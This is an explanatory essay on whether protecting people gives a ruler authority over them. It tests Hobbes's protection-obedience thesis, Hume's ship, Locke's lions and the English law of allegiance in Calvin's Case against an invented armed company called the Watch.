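# Protection as a ground of political authority and claims to obedience

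## What authority is and what a protector would have to show

Political authority is the standing to tell other people what to do and so give them a duty to do it. Rulers have claimed it on the grounds of divine appointment, the consent of the governed and the good that government does. The argument from protection is a version of the last, and says that people owe a ruler obedience in return for keeping raiders and criminals away. Its best-known philosophical form is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where the duty to obey lasts as long as the protection does.

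The wider question of why anyone should obey a government at all is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces it to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates, under sentence of death in Athens in 399 BCE, refuses to escape, partly because he owes the city his birth, upbringing and education. Philosophers have since offered many answers but agreed on none. The question also applies outside government. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that governments and companies already use AI systems to govern people, by which he means settling and enforcing the norms by which an institution runs. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar holds anyone who governs this way to the same standards of justification as other rulers.

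### Power, force and the right to be obeyed

Lazar defines power as one-way control, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. A mugger with a knife has this kind of power, and someone who has it may also give orders. As Owens points out in *What is the Problem with Authority*, a robber who orders a cashier to hand over the money intends to give the cashier a reason to do so. But that reason comes from the weapon. If the cashier notices that the gun is a toy, the reason disappears, and she breaches no duty by keeping the till shut.

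An occupying army that posts curfew hours, runs the courts and collects taxes may have what philosophers call de facto authority, meaning that it claims a right to rule and most people follow its directives. A directive is any order, rule or instruction meant to settle what its addressee does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) adds the condition that many people, or at least the officials, obey because they believe the ruler has the right it claims. Hobbes and the jurist John Austin did not require this belief and thought it enough for the ruler to keep order and secure obedience by threats. On either account, a historian could establish that an army had de facto authority without deciding whether anyone ought to have obeyed it.

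Permission to use force against people does not by itself put them under a duty to obey. A bystander who stops an assault may drag the attacker off and pin him to the ground. The attacker ought to stop, but he already had that duty before the bystander intervened, and the bystander gains no right to direct his life the next day. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of an army that has to occupy a country to stop a third country's indefensible aggression. The army may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, and they may be justified in trying to escape the coercion.

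A decent court has legitimate authority. When a judge awards a disputed strip of land to one neighbour, the other acquires a duty to give it up, even if she thinks the judge misread the deed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with promising. People put themselves under duties by making promises, and a legitimate authority puts other people under duties by issuing directives, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Punishment may give drivers a further reason to slow down, but a rightful command creates a reason apart from any threat, as Kirby stresses in *The Service Conception* (2017), a study of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

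There is also a middle position, in which people have a duty not to interfere with the ruler but no duty to obey it. Foreign governments stand in roughly that relation to a legitimate state. For people living under the ruler, the two duties are closer than they seem. A baseball player who ignores the umpire's rulings, for example, is already interfering with the umpiring.

Writers use "legitimate" and "authority" inconsistently, and this matters for arguments about protection. The academic blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) calls a government "legitimate" when it may make rules and enforce them by coercion, and "authoritative" when people have a moral duty to obey it. Michael Huemer, a philosopher who thinks no state has authority, uses "authority" for both together. Lazar calls power legitimate when its holder keeps to the proper limits and procedures. Rulers can therefore prove that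 they were right to use force, call themselves legitimate on that basis, and leave listeners thinking they have proved a duty to obey.

### The Watch

Raiders attack a river town every autumn. One year an armed company, the Watch, arrives without anyone having asked it to come, and ends the raids. It then gives the residents four orders:

1. The curfew: stay indoors tonight, while raiders are near.
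2. The wall levy: pay towards a wall.
3. The guard ban: hire no other guards.
4. The gag: publish nothing against the Watch.

The Watch has power, and it had permission to fight the raiders. If it claims a right to give these orders and most residents comply, it also has de facto authority. Whether any resident has a duty to obey is still an open question. Each order is less closely connected to the danger than the one before. The curfew deals with one night's threat, and the levy with next year's. The guard ban targets competitors, some of whom might fight raiders just as well, and the gag targets critics, who may pose no danger to the town.

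Huemer gives his students a similar case, described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *The ‘moral illusion’ of governmental authority* (2011). You live in a neighbourhood full of crime that nobody is trying to stop. You hunt down the criminals and lock them in your basement, then bill your neighbours for the service and threaten to lock up anyone who refuses to pay. Huemer observes that most people find this outrageous, though the vigilante is doing what a rudimentary government does. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), Huemer concludes that, since the actions are alike, people judge them differently because of who is acting.

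The case is a good one, but it combines the question of whether the neighbours owe the vigilante payment with the question of whether he may lock them in his basement for not paying. Someone could think that they owe him something for his trouble and still be appalled that he imprisons them. The story shows most clearly that having protected people does not by itself permit a protector to lock them up for not paying. The wall levy raises the separate question of whether they had a duty to pay, without involving imprisonment.

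### Doing it because the Watch said so

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the directives of one's own state or ruler because that state or ruler issued them. Fear of punishment may be a sensible reason to obey, but it is a different kind of reason. Legal obligation is also different, because a tyranny's law can require its subjects to pay a tax whether or not they have a moral duty to pay it. Most theorists also think that other moral considerations can outweigh political obligation, so a defender of political obligation doesn't have to show that people must obey in every case.

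The words "because they are its directives" are the main source of difficulty. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff wrote that to obey someone is to do what he says "because he tells you to do it". Philosophers call a duty of this kind content-independent because, within limits, it holds whatever the directive says. It comes from who issued the directive and how. We can test whether a duty is content-independent by changing the merits of the order while keeping the issuer the same. Suppose that on the night of the curfew one resident can see from her attic that the raiders have gone back upriver. If her duty to stay indoors came from the danger, it has lapsed, but if the Watch has legitimate authority over curfews, she still has that duty, just as the losing neighbour still has a duty to give up the land.

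A protector has practical reasons to want duties like this. A company could hardly run a curfew if it had to convince every household of the case for every order. But an argument from danger tends to justify less, as Huemer argues in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (2025). In his example, a crowded lifeboat is taking on water and too few of the passengers will bail. If threatening them with a gun is the only way to keep the boat afloat, you may do it. But saving the boat doesn't entitle you to rule the passengers afterwards. You can't take money from some to give to others, and they would have no duty to obey you if you tried. You also have no special right to make the threat, since anyone aboard could have done the same.

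The lifeboat case seems to give the right answer about the gag, and about the guard ban unless rival guards would let the raiders in. It helps less with the wall, because a leak is over in an hour or so while the raids come back every autumn, and the case doesn't settle how far ahead a protector may look when deciding what is necessary. Huemer draws libertarian conclusions from the lifeboat, but someone who sees danger as lasting or recurring could accept everything in the story and still allow a good deal of government.

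Philosophers disagree about whether content-independence belongs in the definition of authority. Klosko (2023), in *Content Independence and Political Obligation*, calls it the standard view and argues that nobody can defend it. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* tries to rescue it with a better account of what content-independent reasons are. If Klosko is right, a protector could still show that people ought to follow many of its orders, but only by considering what those orders were for.

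### Why this protector?

Suppose a second company, just as brave but cheaper, is camped across the river. A resident who accepts that she must contribute to the town's defence might propose to pay that company instead. To answer her, the Watch has to show that she owes her support to the Watch in particular. This is the particularity problem, which the political philosopher A. John Simmons put in its usual form. He held that a theory of political obligation has to explain why someone is bound to one particular political community or set of institutions.

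The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Amnesty International. Amnesty protects human rights, and paying it dues would help it do so, yet it can't require dues from people who never joined. They may support another organisation or do their share of good in another way. Similarly, the fact that a state serves justice does not show that a particular person must serve justice by obeying that state.

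The usual reply is that some goods need a single coordinator. A town can hardly have two curfews with different hours, or two half-walls that don't meet, and if one body has to settle such things, the body already doing so has a claim that Amnesty lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stronger version, in which a state doesn't only promote justice but also defines what people owe each other through its rules on property, contract and crime, so nobody can treat her neighbours justly while ignoring those rules. These replies support the Watch on the curfew and perhaps on the wall, but not on the gag. The guard ban is odder because it would solve the particularity problem by force, leaving residents with no other protector to support. A protector that relies on being the only one available should have to explain how it came to be the only one.

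Simmons gives an example closer to the Watch, which came uninvited. One state annexes part of another against the inhabitants' will, then governs them well and provides whatever goods are supposed to justify a state. Many people feel that the new rulers still have no right to be there. Defenders of the view that good results are enough reply that real annexations bring injustice and violence, which may explain the feeling. This reply has some force, and the Watch is a useful test of it. The Watch's arrival reduced the violence, so anyone who still doubts its right to rule must have another reason.

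### Four questions for any argument from protection

Arguments from protection differ a great deal, and four questions help to keep them apart:

- What must the protector do?
- What duty results?
- To whom do people owe it?
- Which of the four orders does it cover?

The Watch may well have made the town safer, as its supporters will say, but that alone doesn't give it a claim to obedience. A flood that smashed the raiders' boats would have made the town just as safe, and nobody owes obedience to a flood. The argument therefore needs some further feature of what the Watch did or is still doing. Perhaps the Watch must keep up the protection, or have been the only force able to provide it, or have residents who accept its help, and it could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Lazar would want more than any of these. On that view, a good end settles only what power is for.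 It leaves open how the powerful may use it and who has the right to hold it, a right that competence alone doesn't give anyone.

The safety that the Watch provides could also give residents any of several duties. They might owe it thanks, a share of its costs, or only a clear road when it rides out. Each of these falls short of a duty to obey the Watch, and an argument that establishes one duty does not establish the others. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, similarly distinguishes showing that having a state is a good idea from showing that the state has the right to rule. A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' symposium on Huemer's book also says that a state is not legitimate merely because everything it does is justified.

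Residents may also owe the duty to one another rather than to the Watch. Someone who slips out during the curfew and leaves her gate unbarred puts the family next door at risk, and the family, not the Watch, has the complaint. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people can owe one another a duty to follow a ruler's directives, because following them is the best way to respect each other's rights. Such a duty gives the Watch no claim of its own. If the neighbours could keep each other just as safe without the Watch, they would no longer have this reason to obey it.

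The sentence about safety is equally true whichever of the four orders the Watch is giving, whether it is imposing the curfew or closing the newspaper. Hobbes and Hume thought that a ruler who secures enough peace and public benefit generally has a claim to obedience, but most later theorists have asked for more. Huemer, in an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), grants that a state may use force to prevent a war of all against all, but only the minimum needed to prevent it. By that standard the Watch has to defend each order separately, and its having ended the raids will help justify some orders more than others.

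## Hobbes: obedience owed for as long as protection lasts

In the last chapter of *Leviathan*, *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes says he wrote the book to set out "the mutuall Relation between Protection and Obedience". He also holds, in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, that a person's obligations all arise from "some act of his own". Protection gives people a reason to submit to a ruler, but their duty to obey comes from submitting, and it ends when the ruler can no longer protect them. If living quietly under a protector counts as submitting, the protector can claim nearly everyone's obedience just by protecting them.

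### From a right to everything to a duty to obey

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he assumes that none of them is strong enough to be safe from the rest. He also assumes that they badly want to stay alive, favour themselves and their friends, and take offence easily. When they quarrel, nobody has the standing to settle the matter.

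In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes gives each of these people a "right of nature", the liberty to do whatever they judge will best keep them alive. Since almost anything might help, everyone in practice has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. This right puts nobody else under a duty, so two hungry people can both have a right to the same apple, and neither wrongs the other by grabbing it.

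Nobody can live safely on these terms. Hobbes therefore holds, as a rule of reason, that people should seek peace where they have some hope of it and defend themselves by any means where they have none. From this he derives a second rule, that people should be willing to give up their right to all things if others will do the same, and should keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. He thinks nobody has to disarm alone, because anyone who did would be exposed to attack.

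For Hobbes, giving up a right means getting out of someone's way. The other person gains no new right, since he already had a right to everything, but he faces one less obstacle, and whoever gave up the right has a duty not to hinder him. A sovereign needs more than non-interference. If the residents of the river town had only laid down their rights in favour of the Watch, they would have to let it build its wall, but they would have no duty to help.

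Hobbes derives the rest from authorization. In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he calls someone who speaks or acts for another an "artificial person" or "actor", and the one who owns those words and actions the "author". An agent who signs a contract binds the author as if the author had signed it, but only if he stays within his commission. Even a bridge or a hospital can have a representative, but since it can't appoint one, its overseer gets his authority from the people who own or govern it. When a group of people has a representative, each of them owns everything he does in their name unless they have limited his authority, in which case none of them owns what he does beyond the limit.

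In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, Hobbes describes the agreement that creates a state. Each person tells every other that he gives up his right to govern himself to this man or assembly, and authorizes all its actions, on condition that the other does the same. The agreement puts no limit on the sovereign's judgement of what peace requires. The resulting duty is content-independent, because people have agreed beforehand to submit their judgement to the sovereign's. They make the agreement with one another, and the sovereign promises nothing. A resident who had joined such an agreement and then ignored the Watch's curfew would be breaking her promise to her neighbours.

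Authorization also takes away the subject's right to complain. Class notes from Pomona College quote the argument from chapter 18: whoever accuses the sovereign of injustice is complaining of something he himself authorized, and nobody can do himself an injustice. Hobbes accepts that this holds even when the sovereign kills an innocent subject. On his account, when King David had Uriah killed, he wronged God, who forbids such things, but not Uriah.

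That is very hard to believe. A woman who gives her lawyer power over all her affairs can still complain if the lawyer robs her. Hobbes might say that she can complain to a court, while no court stands above a sovereign. This would explain why nobody can hear Uriah's complaint, but it doesn't show that he has no complaint. The Pomona notes add that authorization is missing from Hobbes's two earlier political books, *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, and that scholars still have no fully satisfying explanation of why he added it.

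A cautious town might prefer to authorize the Watch for only one season, but Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that such temporary arrangements fail. People who unite under one command for a single battle or war may win, but afterwards they have no common enemy, or disagree about who the enemy is, and start fighting one another. This is in effect his answer to Huemer's lifeboat, where the right to use force ends once the leak is fixed. Hobbes thinks the main danger comes from other people and doesn't go away. This is a good answer for a town with feuds of its own, but the raiders came from outside, so the Watch would have to show that the residents would fight one another without it.

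### Promises made to a conqueror

Residents never chose the Watch, so it can't claim to rule by agreement among them. But in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternall and Despoticall*, Hobbes says that a ruler can also acquire sovereignty by force, and then has the same rights as one whom people have chosen. He writes that people submit out of fear in both cases, whether they fear one another and set up a sovereign by agreement or fear a conqueror.

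For Hobbes, winning a war doesn't by itself give the conqueror any right to obedience. The defeated have to promise it, in words or by some other clear sign, in return for their lives and the liberty of their bodies. A captive in chains has promised nothing and owes nothing, and may break out and even kill his captor without injustice. A captor who wants him to owe obedience has to take off the chains and trust him. Hobbes therefore distinguishes sharply between power and authority, but he thinks a promise made at sword point can turn one into the other.

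Hobbes holds that a promise made from fear is binding. He argues in chapter 21 that acting from fear is still acting freely. A man who throws his cargo overboard to save a sinking ship does so willingly, and could have refused. In chapter 14 he applies this to promises. A prisoner of war released on a promise of ransom has to pay it, and a man who promises money to a thief has to pay too, unless the civil law releases him. Hobbes's reason is that a man may lawfully promise, out of fear, anything he may lawfully do, and must then keep his promise. In chapter 20 he adds that if fear cancelled promises, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey, since all states rest on promises made from fear.

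The ransom promise raises a technical difficulty, because Hobbes also says that promises between people with no common ruler usually lapse as soon as either has reason to distrust the other. Whoever keeps his side first puts himself at the other's mercy. The ransom promise still binds because the captor has already done his part by sparing the prisoner's life, and only the payment is left.

The thief is the least convincing of these examples, and surrender is probably the best. The Pomona College notes point out that most people think an army does wrong if it asks to surrender and then attacks once the enemy relaxes. Armies on every side gain from being able to trust an offer of surrender, because otherwise they would have to fight to the death. The notes still criticise Hobbes for being too casual about duress. Luban (2024) is more favourable, arguing in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*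 that Hobbes's account of coercion withstands the most common objections. Luban traces the idea to Aristotle, and thinks Hobbes substantially reworked his theory between his early books and *Leviathan* to accommodate it.

But surrender supports a much smaller duty than Hobbes needs. A soldier who has surrendered must stop shooting and perhaps not run away. The usefulness of surrender gives him no reason to let his captors decide what he may publish ten years later. Hobbes also mentions, but sets aside, the fact that the conqueror who receives the promise is the one making the threat. If such promises bind as fully as any others, people can acquire rights over others by threatening them.

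### What ends the duty

In chapter 21 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that subjects' obligation lasts as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, "and no longer". His reason is that nobody can give up the right to protect himself when no one else can protect him. He adds that "the end of obedience is protection", where "end" means purpose. The twentieth-century jurist Carl Schmitt took this connection between protection and obedience to be the basic principle of the state.

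Hobbes ties the duty to obey to the sovereign's ability to protect, so a resident whom burglars rob one night still has to obey the Watch if it controls the town. He is less clear about a sovereign that could protect a household but doesn't bother. The household keeps at least the right to defend itself, since Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that this right can't be transferred, but it is uncertain whether its wider duty to obey also ends.

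He works through several cases of changed rule:

- A captured soldier or civilian whom the enemy offers life and liberty may accept, and then becomes the enemy's subject.
- Someone whom the sovereign banishes isn't a subject while the banishment lasts.
- If a king surrenders to a conqueror and becomes his subject, the king's own subjects pass to the conqueror.
- If the conqueror only holds the king prisoner, the king keeps his right, and his subjects go on obeying the magistrates he appointed.

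Subjects can also refuse some commands while the sovereign is still in full control. They don't have to kill or injure themselves, go without food or medicine, or confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. A man ordered into the army may send a capable substitute. Soldiers who run away out of fear act dishonourably but, Hobbes says, not unjustly, unless they enlisted or took the pay. When the country needs everyone who can carry a weapon, they all have to fight. Hobbes's general rule is that subjects must obey a dangerous or dishonourable order only if refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign.

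These protections are weak, because the sovereign can have a soldier shot without injustice even though the soldier's refusal was not unjust. They still put some limits on the content-independent duty to obey, and Hobbes finds those limits by asking what people wanted from a sovereign.

### The Engagement

*Leviathan* came out when people in England had to decide whether to obey a government that many of them thought had no right to rule. In January 1649 Parliament's court had Charles I beheaded. Parliament then abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords and declared England a Commonwealth. *Conquest and consent* (Skinner 2012, reissuing a 1970s essay) notes that this went far beyond what most moderates on Parliament's own side had wanted. The new government asked for a promise, called the Engagement, to be true and faithful to the Commonwealth without a king or House of Lords. From January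 1650 it asked this of all adult men, and those who refused could lose the right to sue in the courts. Many of these men had earlier sworn loyalty to the king.

Several writers urged people to take the oath without pretending that the new rulers had a good title. Anthony Ascham argued that ordinary people in a civil war may lawfully obey whoever actually controls the area where they live. The Commonwealth later made Ascham its ambassador to Spain, where royalist exiles murdered him. According to The Nation's *The First Counter-revolutionary*, *Leviathan* seemed to give the defeated royalists the same advice, which put Hobbes in danger among the exiles in France. Hobbes was proud of the book's effect and later told a critic, the mathematician John Wallis, that it had "framed the minds of a thousand gentlemen to a conscientious obedience".

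English judges had already relied on the connection between protection and allegiance in Calvin's Case of 1608. Hobbes added an account of when allegiance passes to a new ruler. In *A Review, and Conclusion* he complains that recent English books showed people still didn't know when they became subjects of a conqueror. He answers that a person becomes a subject when he is free to submit and consents, in words or by another sufficient sign.

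Hobbes held that an ordinary subject becomes free to submit once the enemy's guards and garrisons control his means of living, because his old sovereign no longer protects him and the enemy does, in exchange for contributions. To royalists who said that submitting would help the enemy, Hobbes replied that a man who submits gives the enemy only part of his estate, whereas he would lose all of it to them by refusing. Soldiers have to hold out longer, because they can't complain of lost protection as long as their old army keeps the field and feeds them.

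Hobbes thinks that someone who lives openly under the new government's protection consents to its rule by doing so, even if nobody has asked him to promise anything. If he lives in its territory secretly, the government may treat him as a spy and put him to death, though he has done it no injustice. A person who was abroad during the conquest becomes a subject only if he comes home and submits.

Hobbes adds a law of nature that restricts changing sides by requiring everyone to do what he can to protect in war the authority that protected him in peace. A royalist gentleman should therefore have fought for the king before making terms with Parliament. Hobbes also advises conquerors not to demand that their new subjects approve of how the war was won. He writes that there is "scarce a Common-wealth in the world, whose beginnings can in conscience be ...", and a ruler who bases his right on the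 justice of his war also gives future rebels an argument. A royalist who accepted this could promise obedience without endorsing the execution of Charles I. Likewise, the Watch wouldn't have to show that anyone had invited it.

### Does protection oblige by itself?

Skinner placed Hobbes among the defenders of the Engagement and at first read him as one of the "de facto" theorists, who held that people owe obedience to whatever government has the power to protect them. Skinner later modified this reading, and others reject it more firmly. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, denies that Hobbes believed might makes right, and counts the role Hobbes gives to consent among his contributions to liberal thought.

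Most of what Hobbes writes about conquest supports Malcolm's reading, especially the claim that a captive in chains owes nothing. The best evidence for the de facto reading is a passage in chapter 20 about infants. A mother who feeds her infant, when she could have abandoned it, gains authority over it. If she abandons it, the authority goes to whoever finds and raises the child. Hobbes says the infant ought to obey the person who preserves it because people become subjects in order to stay alive, and so "every man is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever has the power to save or destroy him. But an infant can't promise anything, so being saved seems to create the duty, and Hobbes seems to have added the promise to fit the rest of his theory.

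Kinch Hoekstra's essay *The De Facto Turn in Hobbes's Political Philosophy* (2004) takes a position between these readings. Hoekstra argues that Hobbes still requires consent but attributes it to people who live under an effective protector. Because everybody wants to survive, they can be presumed to accept whoever is keeping them alive. This reading fits the word "supposed" well, and explains how Hobbes could insist on consent and still tell nearly everyone in England that they had given it.

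This is a good account of what Hobbes thought, but it gives consent little role. A resident might stand in the market square and announce that she doesn't accept the Watch's rule. She hasn't become a subject if consent is required, but she has if protection is enough. Someone who presumes consent has to decide whether her words defeat the presumption. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that people give up rights in order to stay alive, so when someone's words would defeat that purpose, we should assume the speaker didn't understand them. But he uses this to free people from promises that would get them killed. Using it to turn a plain refusal into a promise would make consent impossible to withhold, and her supposed consent would then be no evidence of what she had agreed to.

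On a strict consent reading, the resident isn't safe either, because she is still in a state of war with the Watch and each may use force against the other. Hughes, in *Is Political Obligation Necessary for Obedience?*, bases an interpretation of Hobbes on this right of war. Some philosophers, such as Thomas Senor, think that states couldn't rightly punish anyone if people had no political obligations. Simmons replies that states could still punish breaches of natural law. Hughes thinks Hobbes needs neither claim, because the sovereign may coerce people who resist it just as anyone may fight an enemy. Laws would then be practical conditions for avoiding war and would impose no moral duty. The Watch would be permitted to coerce the resident, but she would have no duty to obey it and would do nothing wrong by getting past its patrols unseen.

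Readers of Hobbes also disagree about how much protection a sovereign has to provide. Some readings, including *Leviathan No More* in the *Review of Politics* (2016), widen protection to include a "commodious", or reasonably comfortable, life. Hobbes does say in chapter 17 that people set up a state for "a more contented life" as well as for survival, and that it should let them feed themselves by their own work. In chapter 30 he says that the safety a sovereign must provide is more than bare preservation. If the duty to obey also depends on this, a ruler who keeps people alive in misery has a weaker claim to obedience than the usual summary of Hobbes suggests. But Hobbes does not say in chapter 21 that the duty ends when life becomes uncomfortable, so providing a comfortable life could be one of the sovereign's tasks without being a condition of obedience.

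### Who decides that protection has failed?

If obedience is due only while protection lasts, someone has to decide whether protection has stopped. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall saw the danger and called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if each subject judges for herself whether she has enough protection, people seem never to have left the state of nature, where everyone acted on private judgement.

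Jean Hampton developed the objection in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). Hobbes wants a sovereign whose decisions are final, because he thinks that any dispute without a final judge can end in war. But he also lets subjects keep the right to defend themselves, and they can't use it without deciding when they are in danger. So each subject keeps judging whether obedience is compatible with staying alive, and the sovereign rules only as long as enough people judge that it is. Hampton concludes that subjects have lent the sovereign their power and can take it back, so they haven't created the absolute ruler Hobbes promised.

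A defender of Hobbes can say that the right is narrow. It covers only a person's own life, and Hobbes expressly denies that anyone may resist the sovereign to defend someone else. One condemned man resisting his execution doesn't start a civil war. But Hobbes weakens this reply by also allowing rebels who face execution to band together and defend one another. He says that they lose this right only when the sovereign offers them a pardon. A ruler facing a large revolt might see little difference between rebelling and defending oneself after rebelling.

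One could also distinguish judging whether protection has failed from judging how best to provide it. Anyone can see whether raiders are in the streets and the Watch has fled. But chapter 20 leaves questions about how best to keep the peace to the sovereign, including whether the levy is too high or the patrols too few. This distinction seems right about the extremes, but some cases fall in between, such as a year with three raids after ten years with none. The commodious-life readings add many more, because people disagree far more about whether they are living well enough than about whether someone has burned down their house.

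Letting only the Watch decide whether it is still protecting the town would be worse for the argument from protection. The Watch would have every reason to decide that it was, so the condition in chapter 21 would have no practical effect. Hampton's objection is strongest against Hobbes's claim that the sovereign must be absolute. Someone who gave up that claim could still hold that obedience depends on protection, and let subjects or a court judge whether the protector was providing it.

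### Hume's ship

David Hume's essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) challenges the idea that living openly under a government is a sign of consent. Hume imagines a man who is carried aboard a ship asleep and wakes at sea, where he can leave only by jumping overboard and drowning. He thinks it absurd to say that this man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on the ship. Hume compares him to a poor peasant or craftsman who speaks no foreign language, lives from day to day on small wages, and can't really choose to leave his country.

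Hobbes would answer that the passenger does choose, like the merchant who throws his cargo into the sea. But the merchant acts, and so does the captive who promises to obey. The captor can tell a prisoner who has promised from one who hasn't. Hume's passenger only stays aboard, and because leaving would mean drowning, he would stay whatever he thought of the captain. Even if fear doesn't cancel consent, staying on the ship is very poor evidence that he has consented.

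The passenger probably should obey the captain in a storm, since everyone aboard might die if he doesn't. That reason would apply even if he had openly refused to obey, so it doesn't depend on his consent. Hume himself based the duty to obey governments on society's need for them. The Watch could defend the curfew this way, but it would then have to show that each order served the town's safety, and Hobbes's account of authorization was supposed to make that unnecessary.

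### Polecats and lions

John Locke accepted that people set up governments for protection but thought that Hobbes's kind of sovereign would make them less safe. In section 93 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which attacks absolute monarchy without naming Hobbes, Locke asks whether people are so foolish that they take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. The polecats and foxes are other people in a state of nature, who are dangerous but roughly equal in strength. The lion is an absolute ruler, who has an army and whose subjects have no judge to turn to if he uses it against them. In Locke's view, they remain in a state of nature with him and are much worse off than they were with each other.

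The objection rests on one of Hobbes's own assumptions. Nobody in his state of nature is invulnerable, which is partly why people there will agree to peace, but his sovereign comes much closer to being invulnerable.

In chapter 20 of Leviathan, Hobbes admitted that people could imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but replied that perpetual war was much worse. He also doubted that anyone could limit a sovereign, because whoever is strong enough to hold the ruler to a limit has the greater power and is therefore the real sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument. If a second body decides whether the ruler has gone too far, either that body has limits too, and someone must judge whether it has kept to them, or it has none and is itself an absolute sovereign.

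Hobbes had some reason to worry about divided power. The Pomona College notes cite the political scientist Juan Linz, who argued in 1990 that presidential systems break down easily because the president and the legislature can both claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles their disputes. Linz found that, besides the United States, only Chile had managed a century and a half of relatively undisturbed constitutional government under a president, and Chilean democracy collapsed in the 1970s. This shows that some ways of dividing power are fragile, but not that a government must be unlimited to keep the peace. The United States has divided power and has had one civil war, and many parliamentary governments keep order although voters can remove them and courts can rule against them. Hobbes compares the worst kind of anarchy with a fairly ordinary absolute ruler and leaves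 too little room for anything between, and the evidence since 1651 favors Locke's side of this argument.

### Hobbes and the four orders

If the residents had authorized the Watch without limit, Hobbes would have them obey all four orders. The curfew is the easiest to justify. The wall levy falls under his principle in chapter 14 that whoever transfers a right also transfers the means of using it, which he illustrates with the right to raise money for soldiers. He would defend the guard ban because he thinks rival armed companies lead to civil war. Even the gag falls within the sovereign's powers and creates the same duty as the curfew, since chapter 20 makes the sovereign the judge of which doctrines people may teach.

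The residents could instead have given the Watch a limited commission, of the kind chapter 16 describes, only to defend the town against raiders. That commission would cover the curfew and a levy for a wall the town needs. It might cover the guard ban if rival patrols kept getting in each other's way. It wouldn't cover the gag unless someone was publishing patrol times.

The residents have gone on living in the town without giving any commission. Hobbes would say that they have submitted by living openly under the Watch's protection, and that what they agreed to depends on the purpose of submitting, which is peace among themselves and defence against enemies. Their agreement would include the gag only if people can't have peace without giving their protector unlimited power, and Locke's objection and the record of limited governments make that hard to accept. If peace doesn't require unlimited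 power, a resident's silence could show at most that she accepts the curfew and perhaps a reasonable levy.

Hobbes would also tell the resident who would rather support the cheaper company across the river that she has to stay with the Watch while it controls the town, and help defend it if the other company attacks. If the Watch loses and she submits to the winners, in his view she owes them everything she owed the Watch, including obedience to the gag if they keep it in force.

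## Allegiance in law: loyalty owed in return for protection

In law, allegiance is the loyalty a person owes a sovereign, and treason is its gravest breach. English judges before Hobbes held that people owe allegiance in return for protection, and that most people owe it from birth, before they can promise anything. Hobbes, by contrast, needed a promise, or something he could count as one, to get from protection to a duty to obey.

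### The boy from Edinburgh

In 1603 King James VI of Scotland inherited the English throne. The two kingdoms kept their own laws, and nobody was sure whether Scots born after that date were foreigners in England, where foreigners couldn't sue over land. Robert Calvin, born in Edinburgh in November 1605, had a claim to a house in Shoreditch, just outside London. His guardians sued Richard and Nicholas Smith for turning him out of it, and the Smiths replied that the boy was an alien.

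The Smiths argued that James held two crowns, so the law should treat him as two kings, each with his own subjects. In 1608 the Lord Chancellor and twelve judges rejected this argument. Coke, one of those judges, reports in *Calvin's Case* that subjects owe allegiance by the law of nature, which is older than the law of any kingdom and can't change. Differences between English and Scots law therefore couldn't divide allegiance, and Calvin could sue.

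Coke defines allegiance as the subject's "true and faithful obedience" and calls it a double tie, because the subject must obey the king and the king must govern and protect the subject. The Latin maxim *protectio trahit subjectionem, et subjectio protectionem* ("protection draws subjection, and subjection protection") expresses this mutual duty. Coke adds that allegiance doesn't begin with the oath that men took in local courts, since many people who had never sworn it still owed allegiance. He didn't need to suppose, as Hobbes later had to, that an infant promises to obey whoever keeps it alive.

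Under the maxim, someone whom the king protects must obey him, and someone who must obey him has a claim to his protection. Commons, of the University of Sheffield, emphasises the claim to protection and reads the judgment as creating a legal status in which natural allegiance gave people protection. The judgment certainly benefited Calvin more than James. The maxim does not settle whether the duty to obey ends when protection stops. Hobbes later argued that it does, but English lawyers did not read the maxim that way for people born as the king's subjects.

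### For life, or for as long as you stay

William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) became the standard account of English law, distinguished natural from local allegiance. People born in the king's dominions owed him natural allegiance all their lives, wherever they went. Foreigners owed him local allegiance only while they were in the country. Thomas Egerton, the Lord Chancellor in Calvin's Case, noted that a foreigner living in England under the king's protection could commit treason though he was not the king's subject, as a Frenchman named Shirley had.

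Blackstone held that allegiance lasts as long as the king's duty to protect. The king must protect his natural-born subjects at all times and in all countries, so they always owe him allegiance, wherever they are. He protects foreigners only while they are in his country, so they owe him allegiance only during that time. Blackstone also called natural allegiance "a debt of gratitude", because the king protects infants when they can't protect themselves. This debt is unusual because it has no set amount and the subject can never discharge it. Blackstone hardly raised the moral question of whether gratitude can create a duty to obey.

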